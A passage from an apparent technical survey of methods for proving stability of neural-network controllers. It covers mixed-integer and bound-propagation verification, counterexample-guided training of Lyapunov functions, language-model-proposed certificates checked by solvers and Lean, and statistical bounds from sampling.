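The constraints force y = z when a = 1 and y = 0 when a = 0. If the machine's dynamics are also piecewise linear, the check becomes a mixed-integer linear program, and the solver returns either a proof or a state that violates the condition. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) used such programs.

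This form describes the network exactly but may only approximate the machine. The sine in a pendulum's equation, for example, must be replaced by straight segments with a guaranteed error bound, and a finer approximation needs more integer variables. The form also suits discrete time better, because in continuous time g multiplies the slope of V by the velocity F, and a product of two varying quantities is not linear even when each factor is.

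### Quadratic constraints

The methods so far divide a problem into cases. Quadratic constraints avoid this by replacing each neuron with inequalities that its input and output always satisfy. For example, the output y = max(0, z) lies between 0 and z, so y(z − y) ≥ 0.

Take dx/dt = −2x + y with y = max(0, x), and V = x²/2. Then g = −2x² + xy. Adding the non-negative term y(x − y) gives

g ≤ −2x² + 2xy − y² = −x² − (x − y)²,

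which is negative for every x other than zero. For a larger network, a semidefinite program chooses how much of each neuron's inequality to add. If V is quadratic and the machine is linear, the program can find V at the same time.

This method loses precision because its proof holds for any function whose output lies between 0 and its input. For example, a network that computes max(0, x) − max(0, x) always outputs zero, but if the constraints require only that each neuron's output lie between 0 and x, they allow any difference from −|x| to |x|. Adding constraints that link neurons reduces this loss but enlarges the program. Yin, Seiler and Arcak used quadratic constraints to prove the pendulum ellipse that Havens and colleagues later enclosed with their worst-case search.

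### Checking one linear piece at a time

The most recent approach, *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), uses a ReLU network as the Lyapunov function V and divides the state space where the gradient of V changes. The resulting pieces are polyhedral, and V is linear plus a constant on each. For example, V = |x₁| + |x₂| needs four neurons and has four pieces, one per quadrant.

Checking that V is positive then takes only a finite number of evaluations. A linear function on a polyhedron takes its smallest value at a corner, so it is enough to compute V at every corner of every piece. The equilibrium has to be a corner, because otherwise V could not have its minimum there.

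For the decrease condition, the slope of V is a fixed vector on each piece, and g is that vector multiplied by F(x). The verifier therefore has to bound only F, not a product of two varying functions, and it does this within each piece by linear bound propagation and branch and bound. In the example, the slope in the first quadrant is (1, 1), so for the cubic system with M equal to the identity, g is −(1 − x'x)(x₁ + x₂) there. This is negative inside the unit disc except at the equilibrium.

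Hyperlyve finds the pieces by starting in one of them and crossing its faces. Crossing a face switches one or more neurons on or off, and a small linear program checks that the resulting piece is not empty. Pieces of the first layer contain the pieces of the next, so separate processors can explore them without coordinating. On a network with five inputs and 300 neurons, Hyperlyve listed 39,835 pieces in 8 seconds, while two earlier programs took 350 and 1,212 seconds. On a network with eight inputs and 512 neurons, it listed 6.4 million pieces in under 16 minutes, while both earlier programs ran out of time after an hour. Hyperlyve was no faster than the earlier programs on the smallest networks.

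Yarbrough and colleagues then compared methods that both learn V and prove it valid. Fossil and LyZNet use dReal, and Li and colleagues' method uses α,β-CROWN. The table gives times in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| System | States | Fossil | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz system, stable setting | 3 | over 3,600 | 251 | 425 | 43 |
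| Two-link arm, neural controller | 4 | over 3,600 | over 3,600 | no usable proof | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model | 3 | 2.6 | 150 | not run | 7.0 |
| Epidemic model | 10 | over 3,600 | not run | not run | 77 |

The pendulum's controller has two layers of six neurons, and the arm's has four layers of 64. The ten-state system has no controller, so the largest system with a learned controller in the comparison has four states, and its proof came close to the time limit. The methods also used networks of different sizes and proved somewhat different properties, so the times give only a rough comparison of their speed.

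Hyperlyve does not check states within 10⁻⁶ of the equilibrium in each coordinate. Fossil leaves out a region with a radius of about 10⁻⁴, and LyZNet, which pairs its neural Lyapunov function with a quadratic one, leaves out a region with a radius of about 10⁻². A smaller region is easier to cover with a proof based on the linearisation, but without such a proof, convergence to the exact equilibrium remains unproven even if the region is tiny. Hyperlyve's theorems assume smooth dynamics, so the controllers in these tests use a smooth activation function instead of ReLUs.

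Under Lyapunov's theorem, Yarbrough and colleagues' result certifies only the largest sublevel set of V that fits inside the box of states they checked, although they present it as a certificate for the whole box. None of their tests checks that trajectories stay in the box, and an arm that starts at the largest angle and is moving outwards leaves it at once. The difference does not matter for the epidemic model if the box covers all infection levels from 0 to 1, because the model keeps them in that range.

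### The 2026 verification competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual competition between general-purpose verifiers. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Of the 13 tools, α,β-CROWN came first, Vibecheck second and PyRAT third.

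The discrete-time Lyapunov condition V(f_π(x)) < V(x) refers to several networks and uses one of them, V, twice. The older format for stating properties allowed neither, so anyone who posed this condition had to merge everything into one large network. The new format, introduced in 2026, allows such conditions to be stated directly and to include nonlinear operations.

The organisers also tightened the rule on counterexamples that meet the conditions only to within a small tolerance. Earlier competitions accepted them, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample that depends on an output tolerance of up to 10⁻⁴ still earns points but no longer overrules another tool's proof. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with V = x², g is within 10⁻⁴ of zero at every state closer than 0.007 to the equilibrium, so with that tolerance any of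 these states would look like a certificate violation.

The overall ranking gives equal weight to many kinds of task, including image classification, so it is a weak guide to performance on Lyapunov conditions. Yarbrough and colleagues tested the top two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, on these conditions, using Lyapunov functions that Hyperlyve had already proved valid. For the pendulum, α,β-CROWN took 14.7 seconds, Vibecheck 6.9 and Hyperlyve 6.5. Vibecheck was the fastest on the Lorenz system. For the two-link arm, both competition tools ran for an hour without an answer, while Hyperlyve took 143 seconds. They also ran for an hour without an answer on the epidemic model with seven or more states, where Hyperlyve took just over three seconds. The test somewhat favours Hyperlyve because the functions came from its own training process.

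### Invariant sets for a controller that cannot change

Many of these methods train V and the controller together, but a regulator who receives a finished controller from a manufacturer can't retrain it. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) looks for a forward-invariant set for such a controller. In discrete time, proving that one step from any state in the set ends in the set is enough, because the same argument then applies to every later step.

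α,β-CROWN can check this for a box, but a box of angles and velocities is rarely invariant, because a machine at the largest angle may still be moving outwards. Song and colleagues therefore train an invertible network T that bends the state space, so that a set with a complicated shape becomes a box in the new coordinates. The verifier checks the map T(f_π(T⁻¹(z))) on the box. If one step never leaves the box, the corresponding set in the original coordinates is also invariant.

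Song and colleagues tested 45 controllers: 20 for a pendulum, 20 for a cart-pole and five for a simplified aircraft that takes off vertically. These systems have two, four and six state variables, and their controllers have 128, 128 and 24 neurons, respectively. Their method found a proved invariant set for every controller. The comparison method found none, but it normally adjusts the controller during the search, and Song and colleagues had switched this off. Its failure is therefore little evidence of how it performs in its intended use.

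The sets varied greatly in size. For the pendulum, their area was 52% to 73% of what experts had asked for. For the cart-pole, their volume was 4% to 150% of the target, but for the aircraft it was at most 0.025%. The typical aircraft set is about as wide as requested in position but fills only about 0.3% of the smallest box that encloses it. It must be very thin in some slanted directions, so an engineer cannot tell from the range of each variable whether a given starting state is inside.

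These proofs show that the machine stays in the set, but not that it converges. A cart-pole that rocks gently forever, like the one in which Cyranka, Church and Lessard found periodic orbits, could still stay in the set. The proofs also cover only the state at each time step, so ruling out a collision between steps requires a separate bound on the motion between them.

### Contraction and a quadrotor with ten states

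A Lyapunov function compares each state with one equilibrium. A contraction proof compares neighbouring trajectories with one another and shows that the distance between them shrinks. This suits a machine that has to follow a changing path. Let J(x) be the matrix of first derivatives of F. The analyst looks for a positive definite matrix M(x), called a metric, that measures small distances near x and satisfies

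MJ + J'M + dM/dt + 2cM ≤ 0,

where dM/dt is the change in M along the motion and "≤ 0" means that the matrix has no positive eigenvalue. Distances between trajectories then shrink at least as fast as e^(−ct), provided that the trajectories and a shortest path between them stay in the region where the inequality holds.

The choice of M matters as much as the choice of V in a Lyapunov proof. For dx/dt = −x + x³, J is −1 + 3x². With M = 1, the condition can hold only where |x| < 0.577, although the basin extends to |x| = 1. With M = 1/(1 − x²)³, the condition holds with c = 1 throughout the basin, because this metric measures distance in the coordinate z = x/√(1 − x²), in which the system becomes dz/dt = −z.

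Harapanahalli and colleagues train two networks together, one for M and one to control a simulated quadrotor. The quadrotor's ten state variables are three positions, three velocities, the thrust and three angles. Each network has two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The region extends 10 units from the centre in each position coordinate, 5 in each velocity, 22.5 degrees in roll and pitch and 90 degrees in yaw.

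The program divides the region into 100 parts by roll and pitch. For each part, linear bound propagation gives a range for every entry of a 10-by-10 matrix that must satisfy the inequality. Checking every combination of extreme entries would take 2¹⁰⁰ tests, but a theorem about such matrices reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Training and proof together took 644 seconds on a desktop computer. By comparison, a uniform grid with 50 points per axis would need almost 10¹⁷ evaluations.

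This learned controller has the most states among these 2026 results, but the proof does not show that the quadrotor stays in the region, and it places no limits on the control inputs. In simulations, some trajectories left the region before returning to the planned path. The guarantee therefore applies only if a tube around the planned path fits inside the region.

The proved bounds on M give a simple, cautious estimate of which starts the guarantee covers. It covers any start whose distance from the path is less than 1/√50 of the distance from the path to the edge of the region. For a quadrotor hovering at the centre, the nearest edge is the roll or pitch limit, 0.39 radians away, so tracking is guaranteed only from starts within about 0.055 of hover, in a norm that adds up position, velocity and angle errors. Calculating distances under M more exactly could give a much larger set, but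 Harapanahalli and colleagues note that this is hard to do.

### How hard the problem is in general

Timeouts are partly due to software, but the problem itself is also hard. Ahmadi proved in 2012 that deciding whether an equilibrium is asymptotically stable is strongly NP-hard, even when the dynamics are polynomials whose terms all have degree three. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve all such problems in polynomial time. "Strongly" means that this remains true when the coefficients are small whole numbers. The theorem concerns systems with a growing number of state variables, so it does not imply that stability is hard to decide for a two-state pendulum.

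Checking a given V is a different problem from finding one. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that checking whether a ReLU network is zero at the origin and positive elsewhere in a region is co-NP-complete. A single state that violates this condition shows that the network fails, but no one knows a kind of short proof that works for every network that satisfies it. They claim that checking the decrease condition is also co-NP-complete. Their argument for hardness applies even to quadratic dynamics. Their argument that the problem is in co-NP assumes that a computer can quickly and exactly confirm that a state violates the condition, which may not hold for every smooth F.

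Typical networks have fewer linear pieces than the worst case. For randomly chosen networks with m neurons and p state variables as inputs, the expected number of pieces grows roughly like m^p/p!. With 100 neurons, that is about 5,000 pieces for two state variables and 1.4 billion for six. The number of state variables therefore limits exact enumeration more than the number of neurons does.

Some stability questions are undecidable. Blondel, Bournez and colleagues proved in 2001 that no program can decide, for every matrix A, whether all trajectories of x_{t+1} = sat(Ax_t) converge to zero, where sat clips each coordinate to [−1, 1]. They proved the same for continuous piecewise linear systems with only three state variables. ReLU networks can represent all of these systems exactly, since sat(z) = max(0, z + 1) − max(0, z − 1) − 1, so no verifier can decide global convergence for every closed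 loop made of ReLUs.

That theorem covers discrete time and convergence from every state. It does not rule out a proof for a particular controller. It also does not apply to checking a given V over a bounded region, because that check concerns only a single step or a rate of change. For differential equations with polynomial right-hand sides, the mathematician Vladimir Arnold conjectured that no algorithm can decide stability. Ahmadi's theorem does not settle this conjecture, because an NP-hard problem may still have an algorithm, though a slow one.

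## How does search help to build a proof?

A verifier needs a candidate Lyapunov function to check. For most learned controllers, nobody can write one down, so a training algorithm has to find it, often while adjusting the controller as well. The usual method is counterexample-guided training, which searches for states where the current candidate violates the Lyapunov conditions and then retrains on them.

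### The training loop

The loop has four steps.

1. Propose a controller π and a function V, usually both neural networks.
2. Search the region for certificate violations, such as states at which V does not decrease.
3. Retrain on the violations and return to step 2 until the search finds no more.
4. Run a verifier over the whole region. If it finds a violation, return to step 3.

A linear system is enough to show how this works:

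dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂, dx₂/dt = −x₂.

The solution starting from (a, b) is x₁ = (a + 10bt)e^(−t) and x₂ = be^(−t), so every trajectory converges to zero. The first candidate, V = x₁² + x₂², changes at the rate −2x₁² + 20x₁x₂ − 2x₂². This rate is 16 at (1, 1), so that point is a certificate violation.

Suppose that training can change only the weight k in V = x₁² + kx₂². At (1, 1) the rate is now 18 − 2k, so any k above 9 removes the violation, and the algorithm might settle on k = 10. The next search finds the point (5, 1), where the rate is 50 − 2k = 30. Retraining on both points requires k above 25. With k = 26, the rate is

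−2(x₁ − 5x₂)² − 2x₂²,

which is negative everywhere except at the equilibrium. Two violations were enough to find a suitable V, but the proof comes from the algebra. A third search that found nothing would not have proved anything.

### Certificate violations and failing starts

The linear system converges from (1, 1), although its distance from the equilibrium first grows from 1.4 to about 4.1. The violation at (1, 1) is therefore not evidence against the controller. It does rule out x₁² + x₂² as a Lyapunov function for any region around the equilibrium, because the function also increases at every point between (1, 1) and the equilibrium.

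A failing start is more serious because no Lyapunov function can certify a region that contains one. Retraining V alone cannot help, so the algorithm has to change the controller or shrink the region. A failing start need not itself violate the certificate's conditions. For example, the state (0, 5) in the reversed Van der Pol oscillator does not.

Certificate violations are also easier to search for than failing starts. A search for failing starts needs long simulations, which may still be inconclusive. To check a state for a certificate violation, the computer evaluates one formula there, and a clearly positive rate of change confirms the violation.

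### From solvers in the loop to one final proof

Chang, Roohi and Gao's *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019) used a satisfiability solver to find the violations. According to Wu, Kantaros and colleagues' *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (2023), the 2019 paper's Lyapunov functions were neural networks but its controllers were linear, and its check left out a small area around the equilibrium. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) instead used mixed-integer programs, for machines whose dynamics are also described by a network. With a solver in the loop, training ends with a proof as soon as the solver finds no violation, but the solver is slow and runs in every round.

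Wu and colleagues therefore look for violations with a gradient search first and call the solver only when that search finds nothing. They require V to fall by at least a fixed amount ζ at every step outside a small box around the equilibrium, so the machine must enter the box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps. The machine may leave the box again, but they prove that if the command at the equilibrium is accurate enough, the machine eventually stays within a distance of the equilibrium that shrinks with the size of the box. They say this was the first automated method to produce a provably stable controller for a cart-pole and for a simplified vertical take-off aircraft.

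*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* removed the solver from the training loop. Gradient searches and extra terms that shape V guide the training, and α,β-CROWN then provides the proof by bound propagation. Earlier methods required V to decrease throughout a chosen box and then kept only the largest sublevel set that fitted inside it. This method instead requires that, at each state in the box, either V is at least ρ, or V decreases and the next state is still in the box. The certified region is the part of the box where V is below ρ.

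The paper illustrates the gain with the closed loop x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t, the function V = x'x and a square with sides of length 2. The new formulation certifies the whole square, while the older one certifies only the inscribed disc, which covers 79% of its area. In a ten-dimensional cube, the inscribed ball would fill only 0.25% of the volume.

Both networks in the 2024 method satisfy some conditions by design. For example, the controller subtracts its own output at the target state and adds the command that holds the machine there, so the target is always an equilibrium. Without this step, the target may not be an equilibrium. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, found that the published code for *Neural Lyapunov Control* forced the command at the target to zero on a path-tracking task that needs a non-zero command.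 A network released with Wang and Fazlyab's *Actor-Critic Physics-Informed Neural Lyapunov Control* (2024) commanded 0.37 at a target that needs zero. In both cases the machine could not rest at the target, so the convergence guarantee was void. A check that leaves out the area around the target can miss this error.

### Choosing the training states

Li and colleagues argue that counterexample-guided training can only refine a controller and a Lyapunov function that already nearly work. Their method, for continuous-time systems, therefore first produces a rough pair and then removes the violations.

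In the first stage, the output of V lies between 0 and 1, and the algorithm trains it to approximate a solution W of Zubov's equation, which is below 1 exactly inside the basin:

W(x) = tanh(a∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖^p dt),

where x(t) is the trajectory from x, and a and p are positive constants. For dx/dt = −x + x³ with a = 1 and p = 2, this gives W = x²/(2 − x²), which rises from 0 at the equilibrium to 1 at the edges of the basin, x = ±1.

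Computing the integral directly would take a long simulation from every training state. The method simulates only a short time T and takes the rest from the network's current estimate:

W(x) = tanh(a∫₀^T ‖x(t)‖^p dt + tanh⁻¹ W(x(T))).

About 50 one-millisecond steps are often sufficient. At the same time, the algorithm adjusts the controller to make V fall faster at the training states.

Random sampling gives poor training states when the machine has many state variables. For the cart-pole, the final region fills less than 1% of the training box, so nearly all random states fall outside it. Training only on outside states tends to shrink the region towards the equilibrium, and training only on inside states gives no signal to enlarge it. The method therefore uses gradient searches to collect a batch of each kind. One batch has V below a threshold close to 1, and the other has V as near to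 1 as possible.

The training box also grows. Periodically, the algorithm simulates trajectories from the current region, keeps those that converge and resizes the box to include the furthest states they reach, plus a margin. In one cart-pole run, the box grew from ±0.4 in every variable to ±4.8 in one, ±3.6 in another and ±13.2 in the others. For discrete-time systems, *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) instead extends the certified region beyond the training box after training.

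In the second stage, the counterexample loop, a gradient search maximises the smallest of ∇V·F, V − c′ and c − V. All three are positive only at a state where V increases and lies between c′ and c. The algorithm keeps the worst violations, retrains on them and penalises large changes to the overall shape of V.

### The excluded inner set

The output of V at the equilibrium is small but not exactly zero, and its lowest point may lie slightly to one side, so some violations near the equilibrium are unavoidable. The verification theorem therefore uses two thresholds, c₁ < c₂, and has two conditions:

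- V decreases at every state in the box where c₁ < V ≤ c₂.
- At every point on the wall of the box where V ≤ c₂, the motion points inwards.

A trajectory that starts in the outer set, where V ≤ c₂, could leave only by raising V above c₂ or crossing the wall, and the conditions rule out both. Li and colleagues conclude that the outer set and the inner set, where V ≤ c₁, are both forward-invariant, and that every trajectory from the outer set enters the inner one in finite time. Strictly, the finite-time claim also requires V to decrease on the surface V = c₁, because otherwise a trajectory could approach that surface forever without reaching it.

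Like other proofs that leave out the area around the equilibrium, this one does not guarantee convergence within the inner set. That set took up less than 0.1% of the region's volume in every formally verified system, but it is wider than that figure suggests. The cart-pole's inner set has 0.003% of the region's volume, and a set with that volume and the region's shape would be about 7% as wide as the region.

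In *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025) handle the inner set by adding a quadratic term x'Px to the neural term in V. They choose P so that V provably decreases near the equilibrium, and use the solver dReal to check the rest of the region. Their method analyses a given closed loop and does not train the controller.

Search also speeds up the proof. Earlier methods found the best thresholds by bisection and reran the whole verification for each new value. Li and colleagues' verifier looks for violations in the part of the box with the worst bound. If it finds one, it raises c₁ or lowers c₂ just enough to exclude the violation. The parts it has already verified remain valid because the band between the thresholds has only narrowed.

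### Three levels of checking

Formal verification becomes very slow as the number of states grows, so Li and colleagues use three levels of checking. The strongest is a formal proof of the theorem's conditions. The second is a strong gradient search that finds no certificate violations. The third is a simulation in which all trajectories from random starts in the outer set converge.

They say that a formal proof implies the other two results. The proof does rule out violations between the thresholds, but the theorem guarantees only that the system reaches the inner set, while the simulations test whether it converges to the equilibrium.

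The table shows the strongest check that each system passed. It also compares the average size of the region over five training runs with the best average from three earlier methods. These are the method of Wu and colleagues and the methods from two 2024 papers, *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* and *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*. The last two columns give example verification times in seconds.

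| System | States | Strongest check passed | Region | Best earlier region | α,β-CROWN | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | Formal proof | 57.6 | 20.2 | 3.9 | 39,265 |
| Double integrator | 2 | Formal proof | 302.5 | 130.3 | 3.0 | 359 |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | Formal proof | 2,947 | 488 | 3.6 | 1,480 |
| Pendulum, weak motor | 2 | Formal proof | 1,169 | 306 | 3.9 | 1,709 |
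| Path tracking, loose limit | 2 | Formal proof | 122.0 | 24.1 | 3.8 | 114 |
| Path tracking, tight limit | 2 | Formal proof | 73.8 | 14.9 | 3.7 | 142 |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Formal proof | 306 | 0.93 | 76,443 | no answer |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | Gradient search | 19,100 | 49.9 | – | – |
| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Gradient search | 6.6 million | 44.5 | – | – |
| Ducted fan | 6 | Gradient search | 43,100 | none | – | – |
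| Full quadrotor | 12 | Trajectories | 1.2 billion | none | – | – |

All five runs succeeded on every system, while the earlier methods failed in some runs on several of them. According to the abstract, the new regions are 5 to 150,000 times as large as the earlier ones, but the double integrator's is only 2.3 times as large. The largest gains are also the least secure, because the six-state regions have no proof of convergence, whereas the earlier methods normally prove theirs. Comparing volumes also exaggerates the difference. The planar quadrotor's region has about 150,000 times the volume of the best earlier one, but it would be only about seven times as wide if the two had the same shape.

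The pendulum figures can also count the same physical position more than once. In one run with the strong motor, the training box extended 30 radians to each side of upright, almost five full turns each way. States within half a turn of upright cover at most about 1,500 units of area in that box, so at least about half of the proved region lies at angles that repeat the same physical positions.

For the systems with two states, α,β-CROWN was 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. The cart-pole has only two more states, but its proof took 21 hours instead of a few seconds. For the planar quadrotor, the verifier needed 2.4 days to prove a much weaker result, that no trajectory leaves the set where V ≤ 0.2. It checked only a very thin band just outside that set, so the proof does not show that trajectories from further out reach it. Li and colleagues attribute the difficulty to loose bounds,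 because the rate of change of V is its slope times the velocity, and linear bounds approximate products poorly.

They also tested what each stage contributes on the cart-pole and the planar quadrotor. With only the first stage, every run passed the trajectory test but failed the gradient search. The controllers appeared to work, but the functions V were not yet valid certificates. With only the second stage, or with random sampling in place of the guided sampling, no run passed any of the three checks.

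### Violations in twelve dimensions

The full quadrotor has twelve state variables: three positions, three angles and their rates of change. The first training stage consistently produced a controller that worked in simulation. Li and colleagues then simulated more than a million trajectories from the estimated region, and all converged. But when they ran longer gradient searches from more starting points, they often found certificate violations, even after extended retraining.

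These violations prove that V fails to decrease at some points in the region. The theorem therefore does not apply to this V with these thresholds, and trajectories might leave the region before they converge. The quadrotor may still recover from those points, as the linear system does from (1, 1), so the violations are not evidence that any start fails.

The simulations are good evidence that the controller recovers from nearly all of the region, but much weaker evidence that the region contains no failing starts. In twelve dimensions, a patch with the same shape as the region and a millionth of its volume would be almost a third as wide, and a million random starts could easily miss it. An engineer could also start simulations at the violations. If those trajectories converged, the fault would more likely lie in V than in the controller. If one failed, it would reveal a problem that random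 sampling had missed.

The contraction proof by Harapanahalli and colleagues covered a quadrotor with ten states, so the number of states is not the only obstacle to a proof.

### Machines that change over time

The methods above assume that the machine's equations stay the same. A rocket becomes lighter as it burns fuel, and a drone may face changing wind. Niloy, Hallmark and colleagues (2026), in *Neural-NPV Control*, train a controller π(x, θ) and a function V(x, θ) that both depend on a measured parameter θ, such as the current mass. V then changes at the rate

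∂V/∂x · F + ∂V/∂θ · dθ/dt,

which has to be negative for every allowed θ and every allowed rate of change dθ/dt. Because the expression is linear in dθ/dt, it is enough to check the extreme rates. With three parameters, that means eight combinations. A state belongs to the estimated region if V is below the threshold for every allowed θ.

Current verifiers do not directly support this last condition, so Niloy and colleagues give no formal proof. They tested a pendulum whose motor varies in strength and a simplified quadrotor with six states in changing wind. For each system, a million simulated trajectories from the region all converged, but the simulations used only one history of θ, and the definition of the region covers every allowed history. About 1% of a million states from a gradient search violated the decrease condition, even with a small tolerance. Their gradient test accepts roughly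 this violation rate, so it is weaker than the second level of Li and colleagues, where the search must find no violations.

Another million pendulum trajectories started anywhere in the full circle of angles, at speeds of up to 6 radians per second, and all of them reached upright. But at least one start at rest in that range must fail, because the controller is a continuous network that receives the sine and cosine of the angle, so the topological obstacle for pendulums applies. Such starts may form a curve with no area, in which case random sampling would almost never hit one. Because failing starts exist, no amount of training can make a proof over the whole range possible.

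### Certificates proposed by language models

A neural Lyapunov function is hard to check partly because it has many parts. A short formula is much easier to check, and large language models have been trained on many such formulas from textbooks and papers. Two projects from 2026 use a language model to generate a candidate function and other software to check it.

In *SLyM* (Fu, Li and You, 2026), a small language model reads the system's equations and proposes which terms V should contain. An optimiser then chooses their coefficients. For the linear system above, the model would only have to propose x₁² and x₂². Each sampled state then gives a linear inequality in the coefficients c₁ and c₂. For example, the point (5, 1) gives 50c₁ − 2c₂ < 0. Because the inequalities are linear, choosing the coefficients is a convex problem and easy to solve.

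The team trained the model on 30,000 systems with known functions. They then added 820 examples that a separate search had solved after the model's own proposals failed. On 109 systems from the control literature, the method found an acceptable function for 92, compared with 68 for a sum-of-squares program. On 600 generated systems, the method found one for 326 and the sum-of-squares program for 174.

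The acceptance test combines solver checks with dense sampling and numerical searches for violations, so these are not all formal proofs. Fu and colleagues also require only that V never increase, which is enough for stability but not for convergence. For example, a frictionless pendulum that swings forever satisfies this condition if V is its energy.

*LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026) accepts only complete proofs. A language model proposes a formula for the certificate and, where necessary, one for the controller. The system breaks the claim into separate conditions and sends each to a satisfiability solver or to Lean, a proof assistant in which a small trusted program checks every step. If a solver finds a counterexample, the model receives it and proposes a new candidate.

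In one example, a machine that starts within 0.6 of the origin must never enter a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the unit circle as a barrier, so part of the proof is to show that the motion points inwards everywhere on the circle. Solvers quickly proved the other three conditions, but this condition contains a cosine, and the only suitable solver timed out after 30 seconds. The model then tried to prove it in Lean, which accepted the third attempt.

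The model may write only the proof and cannot change the statement. An audit also rejects unfinished steps and extra assumptions. A mistake by the model can therefore waste time, but it will not make Lean accept a false proof. The statement can still describe the machine wrongly, and the parts that a solver proves depend on the solver being correct.

The method verified 81 of 105 problems, which include safety and invariance as well as stability. The model's first proposals accounted for 63 of these. On their own, solvers could verify only 59 of the 81 final certificates, even with 15 minutes for each condition. The other 22 all involved non-polynomial systems. On the polynomial systems, Lean took more than eight minutes on average, while solvers took under two seconds.

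Cao and colleagues also rechecked five earlier methods under exact conditions, with no tolerance and no excluded area around the equilibrium. Under their own rules, those methods had verified 19 of the 51 problems they supported, but only 11 of the 19 certificates passed the stricter check. LLM2Cert verified 40 of the 51. But its controllers are short formulas, so these results do not show that a language model could find a certificate for a trained neural network with thousands of parameters.

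## What can sampling guarantee when there is no proof?

If no verifier can finish a proof, an engineer can simulate the closed loop from many random starting states. If every simulation converges, the engineer can calculate an upper limit on the share of starting states that fail. This calculation doesn't require a Lyapunov function, and the limit doesn't depend on the number of state variables, but it can't rule out failures entirely.

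### No failures in N tests

The analyst first fixes a region and a probability distribution over it, such as the uniform one, and then draws N starts independently. Let p be the failing share, the probability that a start drawn this way fails. The probability that all N starts converge is

(1 − p)^N ≤ e^(−pN).

If p is larger than ln(1/b)/N, this probability is less than b. An analyst who sees no failure can therefore state, with confidence 1 − b, that

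p ≤ ln(1/b)/N.

For a million starts and b = 10⁻⁶, the limit is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. At 95% confidence it would be 3 × 10⁻⁶, so requiring the higher confidence raises the limit by less than a factor of five. Making the limit ten times smaller at the same confidence takes ten times as many simulations. The confidence describes the test rather than the controller. If p were above the limit, fewer than one such test in a million would find no failures.

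Random testing can easily miss a small set of failing starts. If one start in a million fails, a million random starts will all converge with probability 1/e, or about 37%. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 4.6 million starts. In the twelve-dimensional region that Li and colleagues estimated for their quadrotor, a failing set this small by volume could still be almost a third as wide as the region itself.

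A test with some failures also limits the failing share, through the Clopper–Pearson bound. If K of the N starts fail, the bound is the failing share at which a test would produce K or fewer failures with probability exactly b. For a million starts and b = 10⁻⁶, the bound is 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ after one failure and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ after ten. The analyst has to report every failure, because the stated confidence no longer holds if the test is repeated until a run has no failures.

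### What the share refers to

The limit applies only to the distribution the analyst sampled. If the machine in service always starts in the same hundredth of the region, the failing share there could be 100 times as high, or 0.14% instead of 0.0014%. If a recurring fault always produces the same failing start, the machine fails every time the fault occurs.

Random sampling can still find failures that a gradient search misses. For example, in the disc with a thin channel of failing starts, two thousand random starts would have a more than 98% chance of hitting the channel at least once.

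The analyst must also choose the region before drawing the samples. Suppose 1% of the starts in a region fail, scattered in small patches. A test of 10,000 starts finds about 100 failures. If the analyst then removes a tiny disc around each failure, the remaining region contains no failing samples, and the zero-failure formula would give a limit of 0.14% on the failing share. The true share is still about 1%, as a fresh set of samples would show.

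### Samples from a worst-case search

The formula multiplies N equal probabilities, which requires independent draws from one distribution. A gradient search does not meet this requirement, because each candidate depends on the one before, and many candidates may move towards the same dent in the basin's edge. If a failing patch covers 1% of the region, 10,000 random starts will almost certainly hit it, but a gradient search whose steps always lead elsewhere will miss it no matter how long it runs.

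If a worst-case search draws its first candidates at random and simulates them, those candidates are an ordinary random sample, but the ones it tries later are not. A search with 100 restarts of 1,000 steps each therefore counts as 100 random tests, not 100,000.

In *SCORE*, Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026) try to estimate the highest rate of change of a Lyapunov function V in a region from the results of a search for it. They leave out a small inner set that the analyst has already certified. The search adds random noise to each uphill step, so that in the long run its candidates follow a known distribution that gives more probability to high values. The method splits the final values into blocks, keeps the highest from each and fits an extreme-value distribution to these maxima. The fitted distribution has a finite upper end, which estimates the true maximum. The method accepts the region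 if an upper confidence bound on that end is below zero and the fit passes a statistical check.

Zanotta and colleagues applied this to a system with 500 state variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%, and they call the result a conditional certificate. The confidence depends on the search having run long enough to reach its long-run distribution, which no general test can confirm. If every run misses the highest peak, the fit describes a lower one. The theory also assumes isolated peaks of a regular shape. For a quadratic peak in n dimensions, the fitted shape parameter should be −2/n, and the estimated upper end lies n/2 scale units above the fitted location. With 500 dimensions that is 250 units, so a small error in the shape parameter can move the estimate a long way.

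### The scenario approach

Training a certificate on random samples breaks the rule that the region must be fixed before the test, because the certificate depends on the samples. The scenario approach accounts for this dependence. It chooses d parameters so that a condition holds at N independent random samples, called scenarios, and bounds the probability that a new sample violates the condition.

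*Sieving out Unnecessary Constraints in Scenario Optimization* (2019) explains that this violation probability is itself random, because a different set of samples would have produced different parameters. The guarantee therefore combines a violation level ε, which limits the share of new samples that break the condition, with a confidence 1 − β, which allows for the risk of drawing what *Chance-constrained Unit Commitment via the Scenario Approach* (2019) calls a "bad" set of scenarios.

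For convex problems, Campi and Garatti proved in 2008 that the violation probability exceeds ε with probability at most

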